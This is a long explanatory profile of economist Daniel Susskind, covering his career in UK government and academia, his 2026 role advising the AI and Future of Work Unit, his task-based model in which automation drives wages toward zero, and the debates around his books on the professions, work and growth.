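# Daniel Susskind: from UK government policy adviser to economist of AI and work

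## Education, government service and academic posts

Daniel Susskind is a British economist and writer who studies how technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects work. He holds the chair of business at Gresham College in London and has written four books. The first, written with his father Richard Susskind, is about the professions, and the later ones are about work, economic growth and how to prepare children for AI. He was previously a policy adviser at the centre of British government, and he returned to advising the government in 2026.

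Throughout his career, Susskind has asked whether people will still have enough paid work as machines grow more capable, and what a society should do if they do not. Economists use the term "technological unemployment" for the outcome they fear, a lasting loss of paid work because machines do the tasks people used to do. A typist who loses a job to the word processor but finds another within a few months is not technologically unemployed in this sense, because the loss of work was temporary.

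Susskind usually analyses work using the task-based approach, which splits jobs into tasks and models whether a person or a machine does each one. A bookkeeper, for example, enters receipts, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and tells the owner when money is running short. If software takes over the first two tasks, the job changes but does not disappear, and the economist has to work out whether employers will want more or fewer bookkeepers. Susskind's doctoral research dealt with problems of this kind.

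### Balliol and Harvard

Susskind took two degrees in economics at Balliol College, Oxford, according to Legal Talk Network's *Daniel Susskind*, a profile that accompanies a January 2016 podcast, and Gresham College's *Daniel Susskind*, an older speaker's note. Neither gives the degrees' titles or years. He has an Oxford doctorate in economics, which may be one of the two Balliol degrees. Most of his short biographies leave out the doctorate, but it appears in Intapp's *Daniel Susskind*, a speaker page from a software company.

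Susskind went to Harvard University as a Kennedy Scholar. The Kennedy Memorial Trust, a British charity, supports study at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its first scholars left for the United States in 1966, and it still makes few awards. *Introducing the Kennedy Scholars for 2026–27* (2026) lists seven. Scholars study a variety of subjects, so the award alone doesn't indicate what Susskind studied. His biographies don't give his course or the year, or say whether he went before, between or after his government jobs.

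### Three jobs at the centre of government

King's College London and Oxford University both list Susskind's government posts as policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, policy analyst in the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street, and senior policy adviser in the Cabinet Office. This is probably the order in which he held them, though neither university confirms it. All three offices served the prime minister but did different work.

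Tony Blair set up the Strategy Unit in the Cabinet Office in 2002, building on the Performance and Innovation Unit, which dated from 1999. It worked on longer-range policy problems that busy ministers tend to put off. A separate Delivery Unit pressed departments to meet their public service targets, while the Policy Unit gave Blair day-to-day advice. David Cameron's government closed the Strategy Unit in November 2010 and moved its functions elsewhere in the Cabinet Office.

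The Policy Unit, which Harold Wilson created in 1974, is older and closer to the prime minister. It works inside 10 Downing Street, and its members advise the prime minister directly. Each prime minister has reshaped it, some filling it with political appointees, some with career civil servants, and more recent ones with a mixture. An analyst there would expect to work on whatever issues the prime minister was dealing with that week.

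The Cabinet Office is a government department whose staff support the Cabinet and coordinate policy between ministries. It formally includes the Prime Minister's Office, although the two operate separately in practice. "Senior policy adviser in the Cabinet Office" is therefore the least informative of Susskind's three titles, because it could describe a post in any of several teams.

The only firm limit on the dates comes from the closure of the Strategy Unit, where Susskind must have worked between 2002 and late 2010, under Blair, Gordon Brown or, at the very end, Cameron. His Cabinet Office job had ended by the time of the Legal Talk Network profile, which refers to it as a past post and doesn't mention Downing Street. The biographies from his universities, publishers and hosts otherwise give no dates for these posts and don't describe his duties, including which policy areas he covered,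 which ministers he worked for or which documents he helped to write. Nothing in these biographies connects the three jobs with technology or employment, so they don't support the natural guess that he first encountered the problem of automation in Whitehall.

### Oxford, King's and Gresham

After leaving government, Susskind returned to Oxford for his doctorate, on technology and employment, and stayed to teach. Legal Talk Network listed him as a lecturer in economics at Balliol around the start of 2016. He then became a Fellow in Economics, a more senior position in an Oxford college. This was before *A World Without Work* came out in January 2020, since Intapp describes him as a fellow who was still finishing his book on the future of work.

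His connection with King's College London began while he was at Balliol. A contributor's note in the Boston Review, written after *A World Without Work*, lists him as a visiting professor at King's and a fellow at Oxford. King's later made him a research professor in its Department of Political Economy. The university's page about him also reports a grant for a joint project on how COVID-19 affected labour markets in the United Kingdom and Japan, but does not describe his part in it. The subject is a slight departure for him, because the pandemic destroyed jobs for reasons that had little to do with machines.

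By the spring of 2024 he held the research professorship and a second Oxford affiliation, as a senior research associate at the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the transcript of a webinar on 25 April at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives both titles. The other panellists were Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, and Russell Wald of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

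In 2025, Susskind became Mercers' School Memorial Professor of Business at Gresham College, which enrols no students and awards no degrees, and whose professors give free public lectures. He is the thirteenth person in the line of professors that Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind* lists, starting with Jules Goddard in 1985. He has lectured there on AI and the future of work. The same page lists him as a digital fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and an associate member of Oxford's economics department. The Balliol fellowship is no longer listed.

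It is unclear whether he still works at King's. He was certainly there in April 2024, and Gresham College still listed him there after appointing him in 2025. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Daniel Susskind* included the research professorship, but Penguin Random House's *Daniel Susskind* did not. An undated biography from another publisher, Hachette Book Group's *Daniel Susskind*, also omits it. Penguin Random House's version must be recent, because it includes an appointment he took up in January 2026, while Stanford's could be older. But both publishers also omit the Oxford economics department, so they may have left out King's only to save space. King's own page is poor evidence either way, because in April 2026 it still described him as an Oxford fellow and listed no book later than *A World Without Work*.

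### Advising government again

Susskind returned to government in January 2026, this time as an outside expert on a panel supporting the new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the cross-government unit on 28 January to monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market and to advise on when new policies were needed. The UK government's press release, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, announced the unit and its expert panel together with a plan to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030.

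The idea for the unit came from outside Whitehall. In January 2025, a three-year inquiry led by the economist Christopher Pissarides and hosted by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, recommended that ministers create such a body. IFOW welcomed the unit in its *DSIT Announcement* (2026); DSIT is Kendall's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to IFOW's summary in *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), the inquiry argued that no single department can manage automation because it affects skills, health, job quality and regional inequality all at once. Blair had used units like the ones Susskind worked in to address a similar coordination problem.

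The panel's duties were to offer strategic insight and to help the unit work with outsiders and deliver its programme. Besides Susskind, the government named the economist Diane Coyle, Abigail Gilbert of IFOW, Naomi Weir of the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, and Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect. The release uses the word "include" when listing these five members, so there may be others.

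In a statement reported by Markson (2026) in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, Clancy warned that the country could run short of higher-level skills later if employers cut junior and graduate jobs now. Susskind spoke more generally, calling the impact of AI on work "one of the great challenges of our time" and proposing no policy. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government’s new AI and Future of Work Unit* repeats his words but adds nothing about his particular role.

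On the day of the launch, the unit also published a review of what economists knew, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). The unit's officials wrote that the available evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy.

Their difficulty starts with the task-based approach. Economists can estimate how "exposed" an occupation is by comparing what AI can do with the abilities the occupation requires. According to the International Monetary Fund, around 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, against about 60% in the United States. The Fund then divides the exposed workers by how much their job's setting protects them. Where mistakes have serious consequences or someone has to take personal responsibility, society may not let AI work unsupervised, so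 it is more likely to help workers than to replace them. About half of the exposed British workers are in such jobs, and the rest have less protection.

An exposure score describes only what AI could do. The unit noted that only around one in five firms used AI or planned to, and that fewer than a third of employees at firms that had adopted AI used it. It also cautioned that researchers had not extensively checked the exposure indices against what later happened to workers.

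Hiring data looked more worrying, but AI may not explain it. McKinsey found that British job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records that employment of early-career workers had dropped by 13% in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones. But interest rates had begun to rise in early 2022, before the public had generative AI tools, and finance, information and professional services are both sensitive to interest rates and exposed to AI. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab thought that rising rates might explain the fall in hiring better than AI did. Using detailed Danish records of workers and workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours, even among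 daily users. Hospitality, where exposure is low, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

The unit concluded that the hiring figures were suggestive but did not establish a cause. It could not yet say with confidence which groups faced the greatest risk, how many new jobs might offset the losses, or how fast people could move between roles. These are serious gaps for Susskind's question, because an economist has to know both why the jobs disappeared and whether the people who lost them found other work to tell technological unemployment from an ordinary slump.

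The unit was independent only briefly. On 5 June 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that a new AI Economics Institute would incorporate it and take a broader interest in the economics of AI. She was replying for the government to a written question that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government published *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) three days later. The Institute belongs jointly to the Treasury and DSIT. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel Prize and was once chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. It took over the unit's work programme and its data partnership with LinkedIn. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. The Institute produces evidence, but departments remain responsible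 for setting policy.

Its research plan, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), addresses the problem that the unit had left. According to the plan, most current estimates cover which tasks AI might be able to perform, and the Institute wants evidence of what firms have actually done with the technology. It also wants to test assumptions in existing economic models, such as how readily firms replace workers with machines and how easily those workers move to other jobs, and to study how AI affects the division of income between workers and the owners of capital.

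It is unclear what became of the expert panel. The June paper does not mention it, but promises an advisory board with members from academia, business and labour market institutions, to be named later. In July, the government created a Minister for the Future of Work and gave a new Minister for AI a place at Cabinet meetings. That month, IFOW still described the panel as an independent body supporting the unit, and Penguin Random House still listed Susskind as a member. Both descriptions could be based on the January announcement, so they do not establish whether the panel survived the merger.

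## The doctoral research on machines and wages

In his doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016), Susskind argued against the optimism he found among labour economists. His main target was a 2015 survey by the MIT economist David Autor, who asked why so many jobs remained after so much automation. Autor answered that people "overstate the extent of machine substitution for labour" and overlook how machines raise the value of the work that remains. For example, when a spreadsheet takes over an accountant's arithmetic, an hour of the accountant's advice is worth more because it rests on better figures.

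Susskind accepted that this happens, but argued that the optimists relied on two assumptions they had not justified. They assumed that machines would remain unable to do a large set of tasks, so displaced workers would always have other work to do. They also assumed, where they considered demand at all, that people's new spending would create work for other people. In response, he quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour" and reinterpreted it to mean that demand for goods is demand for the tasks that go into making them, which machines may be better placed to do.

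### Tasks that nobody can put into rules

The assumption about machines comes from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, and economists call it the ALM hypothesis after their initials. The three authors divided tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, which do not. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones.

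They based the distinction on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced driver, for example, cannot fully explain how to drive. They argued that programmers cannot give a machine rules that nobody can state, and gave driving through city traffic as one example of a non-routine task.

The hypothesis explained the late twentieth century well, when middle-skilled jobs, which involved a lot of routine work, declined in many countries. It predicted later developments poorly. A type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, although Susskind concedes that it had a low level of autonomy. In 2015 Autor named recognising a bird species from a fleeting glimpse as a task that computers could not readily do, and an app for it came out that year.

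In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), a revised chapter of the thesis, Susskind traced the mistake to an old idea of how AI works. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by asking a specialist how to do a task and turning the answers into rules. Later systems find their own rules in data. Researchers at Stanford, for instance, built one that detects skin cancer from photographs about as accurately as dermatologists. The patterns it finds in 129,450 past cases need not be the ones doctors use.

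Some of the Stanford researchers later worried about one of those patterns, the presence of a ruler in the photograph. Doctors are more likely to measure a mark that looks suspicious, so the ruler may have helped the system guess the answer. Susskind discusses the problem in *Technological Unemployment* (2021), a handbook chapter, and notes that the system still appeared to outperform doctors on new photographs. The problem casts some doubt on the system's accuracy, but it supports his point about method, because a system that relied on rulers would be using a different method from dermatologists.

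Autor thought instead that such systems learn from human examples and so recover the unspoken rules people follow, which would mean that many non-routine tasks had been routine all along. On that view, automation can go only as far as engineers can uncover human methods. Susskind thinks it can go further, because a machine may succeed with a method no person has ever used.

He therefore proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine can do it by following some routine, whether or not that routine resembles a person's. In his general hypothesis, machines replace people in routinisable tasks and complement them in the rest, and the set of routinisable tasks changes over time. The ALM hypothesis is the special case in which machines can only copy people, so the routinisable tasks are exactly the routine ones.

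Susskind's hypothesis covers more than the old one but predicts less. Autor, Levy and Murnane asked whether a worker could explain the task, a test that anyone could apply in advance. Susskind treats the answer as only one signal among several and gives no equally simple test, so the surest evidence that a task is routinisable is a machine that already does it.

His evidence from the labour market is also thin. Autor and Price had found that Americans' work on non-routine analytical tasks declined between 2000 and 2006 and was still below its 2000 level in 2009, although the ALM hypothesis implied a rise. Susskind suggested that machines had begun to take over such tasks. But most of the systems he cites as examples appeared after 2009, so they can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

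### A model in which wages fall to zero

Susskind worked out how pay changes if machines can perform non-routine tasks in *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017). The paper simplifies the model in his thesis by having one kind of worker instead of two.

Susskind divides machines into two kinds. Traditional capital, such as a delivery driver's van, makes a worker's tasks more valuable but cannot do them. Advanced capital can do the worker's tasks, as a self-driving system would. The van is just as useful when the system drives it, but the firm no longer needs the driver.

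Economists call two inputs "q-complements" when more of one raises the marginal product of the other, which is the extra output from one more unit of it. For example, more vans raise the marginal product of driving. In the older models the benefit went to human drivers, because only people could drive. Susskind's model lets machines drive too, so the benefit goes to a machine if it does the driving instead of a person.

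The economy makes a range of goods, numbered by *i* from 0 to 1, and each good requires two tasks:

x(i) = z₁(i)^ψ × z₂(i)^(1−ψ)

z₁(i) = a_A(i)K_A(i) + a_H(i)L(i)

z₂(i) = a_K(i)K(i)

Here *L* is labour, *K_A* is advanced capital, *K* is traditional capital, and each *a* is the productivity of the corresponding input. The plus sign in the second line means that workers and advanced machines are perfect substitutes in the first task. Only traditional capital can do the second task. Because the first line multiplies the two tasks, more of either raises the marginal product of the other. The exponent ψ, between 0 and 1, is the share of spending on each good that goes to the first task.

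Susskind orders the contested tasks from simple to complex and assumes that people's advantage over machines grows with complexity. A unit of task *i* costs a firm w/a_H(i) from a worker, where *w* is the wage, and r_A/a_A(i) from a machine, where *r_A* is the machine's rent. The firm chooses the cheaper option, so advanced capital does every task below a single cut-off, *ī*, and people do every task above it. Consumers spend equally on all goods, so workers receive a share ψ(1 − ī) of national income, advanced capital receives ψī, and traditional capital receives the remaining 1 − ψ.

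When traditional capital improves, the cut-off stays where it is and workers keep their share of a larger income. Improvements in advanced capital move the cut-off up, which Susskind calls task encroachment, and workers' share shrinks.

Workers' share of income can fall without lowering their wage if total income grows fast enough. To find out what happens to the wage, Susskind adds saving to the model. Households turn their savings into advanced capital, whose productivity also grows at a constant rate, *g*. The stock of traditional capital and the productivity of workers stay fixed.

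In a standard growth model, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, which discourages further saving. In this model, machines also spread into new tasks, and this offsets the falling return. Households keep adding machines, which raises the cut-off, and the economy cannot settle until the cut-off reaches 1.

The wage falls because a worker cannot charge more for a task than a machine would cost. At the cut-off the two costs are equal, so:

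w = r_A × a_H(ī) / a_A(ī)

The machine's rent settles at a constant, ρ + ψg/(1 − ψ), where ρ measures households' impatience to consume. The worker's productivity does not grow, while the machine's grows without limit, so the wage falls towards zero.

A small example with invented figures shows the same thing. There are ten goods, and so ten contested tasks, and ψ is one half. The economy has 60 workers and 40 advanced machines. A worker completes 20 units of any task, while a machine completes 27 units of the simplest task, 25 of the next, and so on down to 9 of the hardest. At the prices that balance this economy, machines do tasks 1 to 4 and workers do tasks 5 to 10. Then each machine becomes twice as productive, and saving raises the number of machines to 200.

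| | At the start | Better machines, able to do any task | Better machines, able to do only tasks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left to workers | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Workers' share of income | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Total output (start = 100) | 100 | 203 | 158 |
| Pay per worker (start = 100) | 100 | 68 | 158 |

Output and pay are adjusted for the prices of all ten goods. The last column shows the case with a firm limit on what machines can do, as under the ALM hypothesis. In that case, better machines raise pay by more than half. Without the limit, they double output and reduce pay by about a third.

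In the model, the wage adjusts so that every worker has a job even as pay falls toward zero. Technological unemployment occurs only in the limit, when no tasks remain for workers. Susskind later filled this gap by arguing that some people would choose not to work once pay fell low enough. He proves that the economy must reach this limit, but his account of how it gets there has weaker support because he had to simulate it, and he warns that the simulation does not work for all values of the inputs.

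### Where the gains go

In *Robot Arithmetic*, also published in 2017, Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning of the London School of Economics came to almost the opposite conclusion. They start from the premise that firms buy machines to cut costs. Lower costs bring lower prices, which leave customers with money to spend on other things, and that spending creates jobs elsewhere.

They then test this reasoning in a general model with competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. They compare the long-run outcomes of economies with different levels of technology. Better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show that they have become cheaper. Even without that condition, at least one type of worker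 must gain, and if people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain.

The intuition is that the gains from technology have to go to someone. Firms can always build more machines, and competition keeps the return on them down. The supply of workers can't be expanded in the same way, so workers receive the remaining gains. The journal version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), summarizes the result slightly more cautiously, describing new technology as "unlikely" to lower wages for everyone.

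Susskind's model has only one type of worker, but this result doesn't guarantee that their wage rises, because he also fixes the supply of traditional capital. Caselli and Manning allow for such an exception. They write that if robots needed a rare earth, its owners might collect the gains instead of workers. Traditional capital plays the same role in Susskind's model, and its rent keeps rising. That is a strange role for vans and other ordinary equipment, which firms can normally buy more of.

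Even if firms could buy more vans, the wage would still fall. Machines could then produce some goods without any scarce input, which brings the model close to another exception that Caselli and Manning describe. If robots become identical to people, labour is no longer scarce, and wages and prices both fall to zero. They call this an economy of "total abundance" and say that explaining how it would come about requires a different kind of model. They cite Susskind's paper as a study of relative wages and inequality but do not discuss his claim that the wage itself falls.

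### New tasks for people, or for machines

Susskind's 2017 model also has a fixed list of tasks, and in real economies the list grows. Daron Acemoglu, who later appeared with him at Brookings, and Pascual Restrepo based their case for optimism on this growth. They agree that machines displace people, and in *A task-based approach to inequality* (2022) they define automation as technology that expands the set of tasks capital can perform. But in a paper first circulated in 2016, they argued that displacement sets off a correction by making labour cheaper, which gives producers a reason to invent new tasks in which people do better than machines. As evidence that new work appears, they pointed out that about 70% of American software developers in 2000 held new job titles.

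Acemoglu and Restrepo were partly replying to the economist Wassily Leontief, who had feared that computers would replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. They wrote that people differ from horses because people have the advantage in new and more complex tasks.

Susskind noted that a new job title does not necessarily mean a new task. His more serious reply, in the 2017 paper, was that the same mechanism should have created new work for horses. Tractors made horses cheap, which gave producers the same reason to invent new tasks for them, but producers did not, because machines were better at everything horses could do. A low wage creates new work for people only if they are still good at something that machines are not, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had assumed that they would be.

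In his 2020 book *A World Without Work*, Susskind called this the "superiority assumption", the belief that people will be best placed to do whatever tasks a growing economy requires. He applied it to demand as well. Richer consumers will want more and different things, but machines may produce them. Continued task encroachment also weakens the complementing force, through which technology raises demand for people in other tasks.

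He had been more open to new tasks in the thesis. There he added new goods at the complex end of the line, where people have the advantage. New goods raised the wage relative to the return on machines and better machines lowered it, so the net effect could go either way. The effect of shifts in spending among existing goods was just as uncertain. If consumers turned to goods that required more complex tasks, high-skilled workers might recover what they had lost to machines, while low-skilled workers would fall further behind.

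The horse argument shows that new work for people is not guaranteed, but we can't infer from it when that work will run out. Susskind thinks people are still so far ahead of machines that it is reasonable to expect new tasks for them for now. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model includes a "horse equilibrium", in which technology impoverishes workers, but the economy avoids it as long as new tasks keep coming. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people's advantage will last.

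Susskind also cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This is good evidence that a technology can harm workers more than it helps them over a couple of decades. But the research covers one kind of machine and provides little evidence on whether new tasks would later make up for the loss.

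### The assumptions that decide the dispute

The most important question is whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. Suppose that in the ten-task economy they could never do tasks 9 and 10. Workers' share of income would stop falling at 10%, and they would earn more than they did at the start once output had more than tripled. The wage falls to zero only if no task is permanently reserved for people and new tasks suited to them do not appear fast enough.

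Susskind later makes the more modest argument that machines need not do everything, since some tasks may be impossible or unprofitable to automate, and people may prefer a human being for others. He worries that no economic law ensures enough demand for the remaining tasks to keep everyone in decently paid work. That is plausible, but the 2017 model does not establish it, because its result depends on machines taking every task.

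Whether workers gain also depends on what remains scarce. In Caselli and Manning's model, workers gain because labour is the only input that nobody can produce. If machines can replace labour, or if production depends on something else in limited supply, the gains can go to the owners of capital or of that other input. Susskind concluded that who owns capital would matter more and more.

The dispute also depends on how much workers differ. In the 2017 model they are identical and can all move to the most complex tasks, so none is held back by a lack of skill. Actual workers may not be able to move, and some could lose their livelihoods long before machines took over every task. Autor now focuses on differences in skill in his own work. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson argue that automation can raise or lower the value of the tasks left in a job, depending on whether those tasks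 require more or less expertise than before.

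## Three books on the professions, work and growth

Susskind published his first book, *The Future of the Professions* (2015), before he had finished his doctorate. He and his father, Richard, began the research for it in 2010, asking how technology would affect doctors, lawyers, teachers and accountants. The Financial Times and New Scientist named it a book of the year, according to Oxford Martin School's *A world without work* (2020). He wrote the next two alone. *A World Without Work* (2020) extends the question to all workers, and *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024) deals with where prosperity comes from and its downsides.

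### Expertise without professionals

The Susskinds believe professions exist because nobody can know everything, and people with an illness or a contract dispute need knowledge they don't have. In *The Future of the Professions*, a paper that summarises the book, Susskind and Susskind (2018) describe a "grand bargain" in which society gives doctors, lawyers and others the exclusive right to provide certain services. In return, each profession maintains and applies the knowledge in its field. They think this bargain now works badly, mainly because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional, or any professional at all.

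The Susskinds break professional work into tasks, whereas many professionals think of each case as a single piece of skilled work. The Susskinds find that many of these tasks are fairly simple, so a less qualified person or a machine can do them. The bank J.P. Morgan uses a program that scans loan agreements in seconds, a job that reportedly took lawyers 360,000 hours a year. The Associated Press uses algorithms to produce 15 times as many company earnings reports as its journalists did alone.

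The Susskinds describe two possible futures. In one, professionals keep their traditional role and use technology to work more efficiently. In the other, machines and new kinds of workers gradually take over the professionals' tasks. The Susskinds expect both to happen side by side for some time, and the second to prevail in the long run. In an article for general readers, they predicted that this second future would overtake most professionals "within decades".

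Fully automatic expertise is only one of six models the Susskinds set out. Professionals might work through online platforms instead of firms, or a nurse with a diagnostic system might do what only a doctor could do before. Specialists can write their knowledge into software, as tax preparation companies do. Patients can advise one another, and more than 600,000 had joined one network to do so. Designers can also build rules into everyday systems, just as a card game on a phone blocks illegal moves. The Susskinds predict that in the medium term professionals will move into new roles, such as data scientist and process analyst, without mass unemployment. They are less sure that people trained in the old habits will adapt.

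The obvious objection is that clients need human judgement and empathy. *Are only poets safe from robots*, Prospect's review of the book, adds that law and medicine require a trust that can exist only between people. The Susskinds answer that clients want judgement because they face uncertainty, so the question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. The machine need not think like a person, a point Daniel Susskind also made against the ALM hypothesis. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by considering up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player manages about 100 in a turn.

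Daniel Susskind told Andy Fitch in a Los Angeles Review of Books interview that accountants often insisted their clients came for the personal touch. He would reply that the clients came to get their taxes done. But he accepts that people sometimes value how a service is provided as well as its result. Diners feel short-changed when a machine makes their coffee from a capsule, even though people struggle to taste the difference, and patients may care much more about having a person at the bedside.

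In *Automating the Professions?*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale points out that professionals constantly deal with conflicts between values, which better handling of uncertainty would not resolve. When an American health insurer decides whether a patient should have to travel 25 miles or 50 to see a specialist, more data will not settle what is fair. Lawyers, too, owe duties to both the client and the court. Pasquale argues that defining the task is often part of the job, and that a person should be answerable for that decision.

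The Susskinds could reply that people can keep those decisions while machines take the rest of the work. They themselves ask whether a machine should ever pass a life sentence or turn off life support. Pasquale is probably right that such conflicts come up in ordinary practice as well as in extreme cases, but this protects only part of each job, and we still don't know how many professionals society would need. The Susskinds are also right that many people now have no professional to turn to, so without software they would get no help. That argument is stronger for a simple will than for a lawsuit against a large company, which, as Pasquale points out, would have human lawyers.

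Pasquale also cites the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of paralegals grew strongly while software took over much of their work searching documents. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind explains why employment can grow in an occupation even as software takes over some of its tasks, and why he expects this to become less common.

### The force that protects workers

New technology affects the demand for workers in two ways. The substituting force displaces people from the tasks that machines take over, and the complementing force raises demand for people in other tasks. Worried observers in earlier centuries could easily see the substituting force but tended to overlook the complementing one. In his Gresham lecture *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) calls the period in which the complementing force has prevailed the "Age of Labour".

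The complementing force works in three ways, as the writer Calum Chace explains in *Technological unemployment and economists*, a review of the book. Machines make some workers more productive. Design software did this for architects, though it also reduced the need for draughtsmen. Machines also make the economy larger, and a richer population buys more of everything. Finally, they change what the economy produces, so workers move from farms to factories and later to offices.

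Susskind also repeats a well-known story that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. Chace thinks the story is almost certainly untrue. He attributes the new branches to a 1994 law that let American banks expand across state lines, and notes that there was no similar increase in Europe. If he is right, a popular example of the complementing force is wrong, but this hardly weakens Susskind's argument that people should rely less on that force.

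All three effects help workers only if people do the additional work, an assumption Susskind had already questioned in his dispute with Acemoglu and Restrepo. Design software makes an architect more valuable until the software can produce the design too. Susskind expects machines to meet more of the extra demand as task encroachment continues.

His argument does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can do. An employer can use one system to read contracts, another to predict court rulings and a third to draft documents, and so need fewer lawyers, even though none of them could do a lawyer's whole job. Susskind told Fitch that he doubted AGI would arrive soon but expected narrow systems to have dramatic effects on work. Whether those effects include a lasting shortage of work depends on how fast new tasks for people appear,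 which he doesn't estimate. He expects the change to take decades and admits he does not know when it will come.

### Two kinds of technological unemployment

Susskind distinguishes frictional technological unemployment, in which there is work but some people cannot or will not take it, from structural technological unemployment, in which there is not enough work for everyone. He expects the frictional kind to be the main problem for a couple of decades after 2020.

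Lack of skills is the familiar reason people don't move into new jobs. They may also live far from those jobs, or refuse work that doesn't fit their idea of themselves. In his interview with Benedict King in *The Best Books on the Future of Work*, Susskind gave the example of American men who had lost factory jobs and would rather stay unemployed than enter occupations they associate with women. Women hold 92.2% of nursing jobs in the United States and 97.7% of teaching jobs in kindergartens and primary schools.

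Governments usually respond to automation with education. Susskind supports this for now but thinks it has limits. Countries find it hard to get more than about 90% of people through secondary school or more than half through university. A new qualification also doesn't help a worker who lives too far from the available jobs, and if there are too few jobs, it mostly changes who gets them.

Structural unemployment would make inequality worse, because most people have no income except their pay. Susskind sees it as an extreme version of an existing problem, since the labour market pays some people very little and might one day pay them nothing. The economy as a whole would still be rich. World output per person was approaching $11,000 a year when he spoke to King, compared with a few hundred of today's dollars for most of history.

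He also worries about the companies that own the machines, more because of their political power than their profits. If a software company makes driverless cars that cannot exceed the speed limit, it takes away every passenger's choice about whether to obey the law. Competition authorities employ economists to study prices and market shares, which is little help with questions about liberty or democracy. Susskind therefore proposes a separate regulator for political power, with staff trained in subjects such as moral philosophy and political science.

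People without work might also lose their sense of purpose. Susskind discusses Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed in 1930. Two years later, three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. Researchers led by Marie Jahoda found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and that unemployed men walked more slowly. But these people had also lost their wages during a depression, so the study cannot separate the effect of idleness from that of poverty. Susskind thinks the connection between work and meaning is weaker than people suppose. Almost 40% of British workers think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he argues that the connection varies widely between workers and has changed over time, so it is risky to base a policy on a single view of it.

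### The Big State and the conditional basic income

Susskind calls for a "Big State" to share out income when the labour market no longer does so. The state would tax valuable capital and pass the revenue to people who have little capital. It would also hold some capital for all citizens in a wealth fund, as Norway and Alaska already do. He does not want officials to plan production, which he thinks markets do better.

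Part of the money would pay for a basic income. A universal basic income goes to everyone without conditions, which solves the distribution problem but leaves what Susskind calls the "contribution problem", that workers may resent supporting people who could contribute but don't. His conditional basic income would require recipients to do something their community values. According to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*, his suggestions include caring, education, political activity and the arts, though he finds it hard to say exactly what should count. He points out that about 15 million people in Britain already volunteer regularly, work that the Bank of England values at £50 billion a year.

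Susskind also wants governments to adopt "leisure policies" to help people use their free time well. Chace finds the whole programme intrusive. He fears an authoritarian state, or at least a patronising one, and thinks a basic income would keep people alive but poor.

Susskind can answer that governments already do much of this on a small scale. They keep museums free, make sure children learn to swim, and commonly expect unemployed people to look for work in return for benefits. A wealth fund could also raise incomes above a bare minimum if returns on capital were high enough. When the pandemic stopped people from working in 2020, Britain paid up to 80% of the wages of about 10 million employees, and the public accepted it.

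The pandemic is weaker evidence for a permanent scheme. Britain borrowed the money, and Susskind doubts that people would keep accepting payments without work once the emergency passed. Requiring recipients to contribute might ease the resentment, but officials would then have to decide whether writing poetry or attending political meetings counts, and check that people did it. That would give the state considerable power over people with no other income, which is close to what Chace fears. Dialogue Review's *A world with vastly fewer jobs will threaten social order* also notes that the rich people and companies who would pay for these plans are good at avoiding tax.

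### Growth and its price

All these remedies assume a prosperous economy, which *Growth* shows is historically unusual. Susskind points out that people lived close to subsistence for most of humanity's 300,000 years, and that living standards began their sustained rise only around 1800. Purdy (2025), in *Rethinking economic growth*, reviews the book alongside Angus Maddison's estimates, in which world output per person grew by about 0.05% a year between 1000 and 1820 and by 2.91% a year between 1950 and 1973. Income takes nearly 1,400 years to double at the earlier rate and about 24 at the later one. The early figures are educated guesses, and Purdy adds that some hunter-gatherers lived quite comfortably, but the change after 1800 is still sharp.

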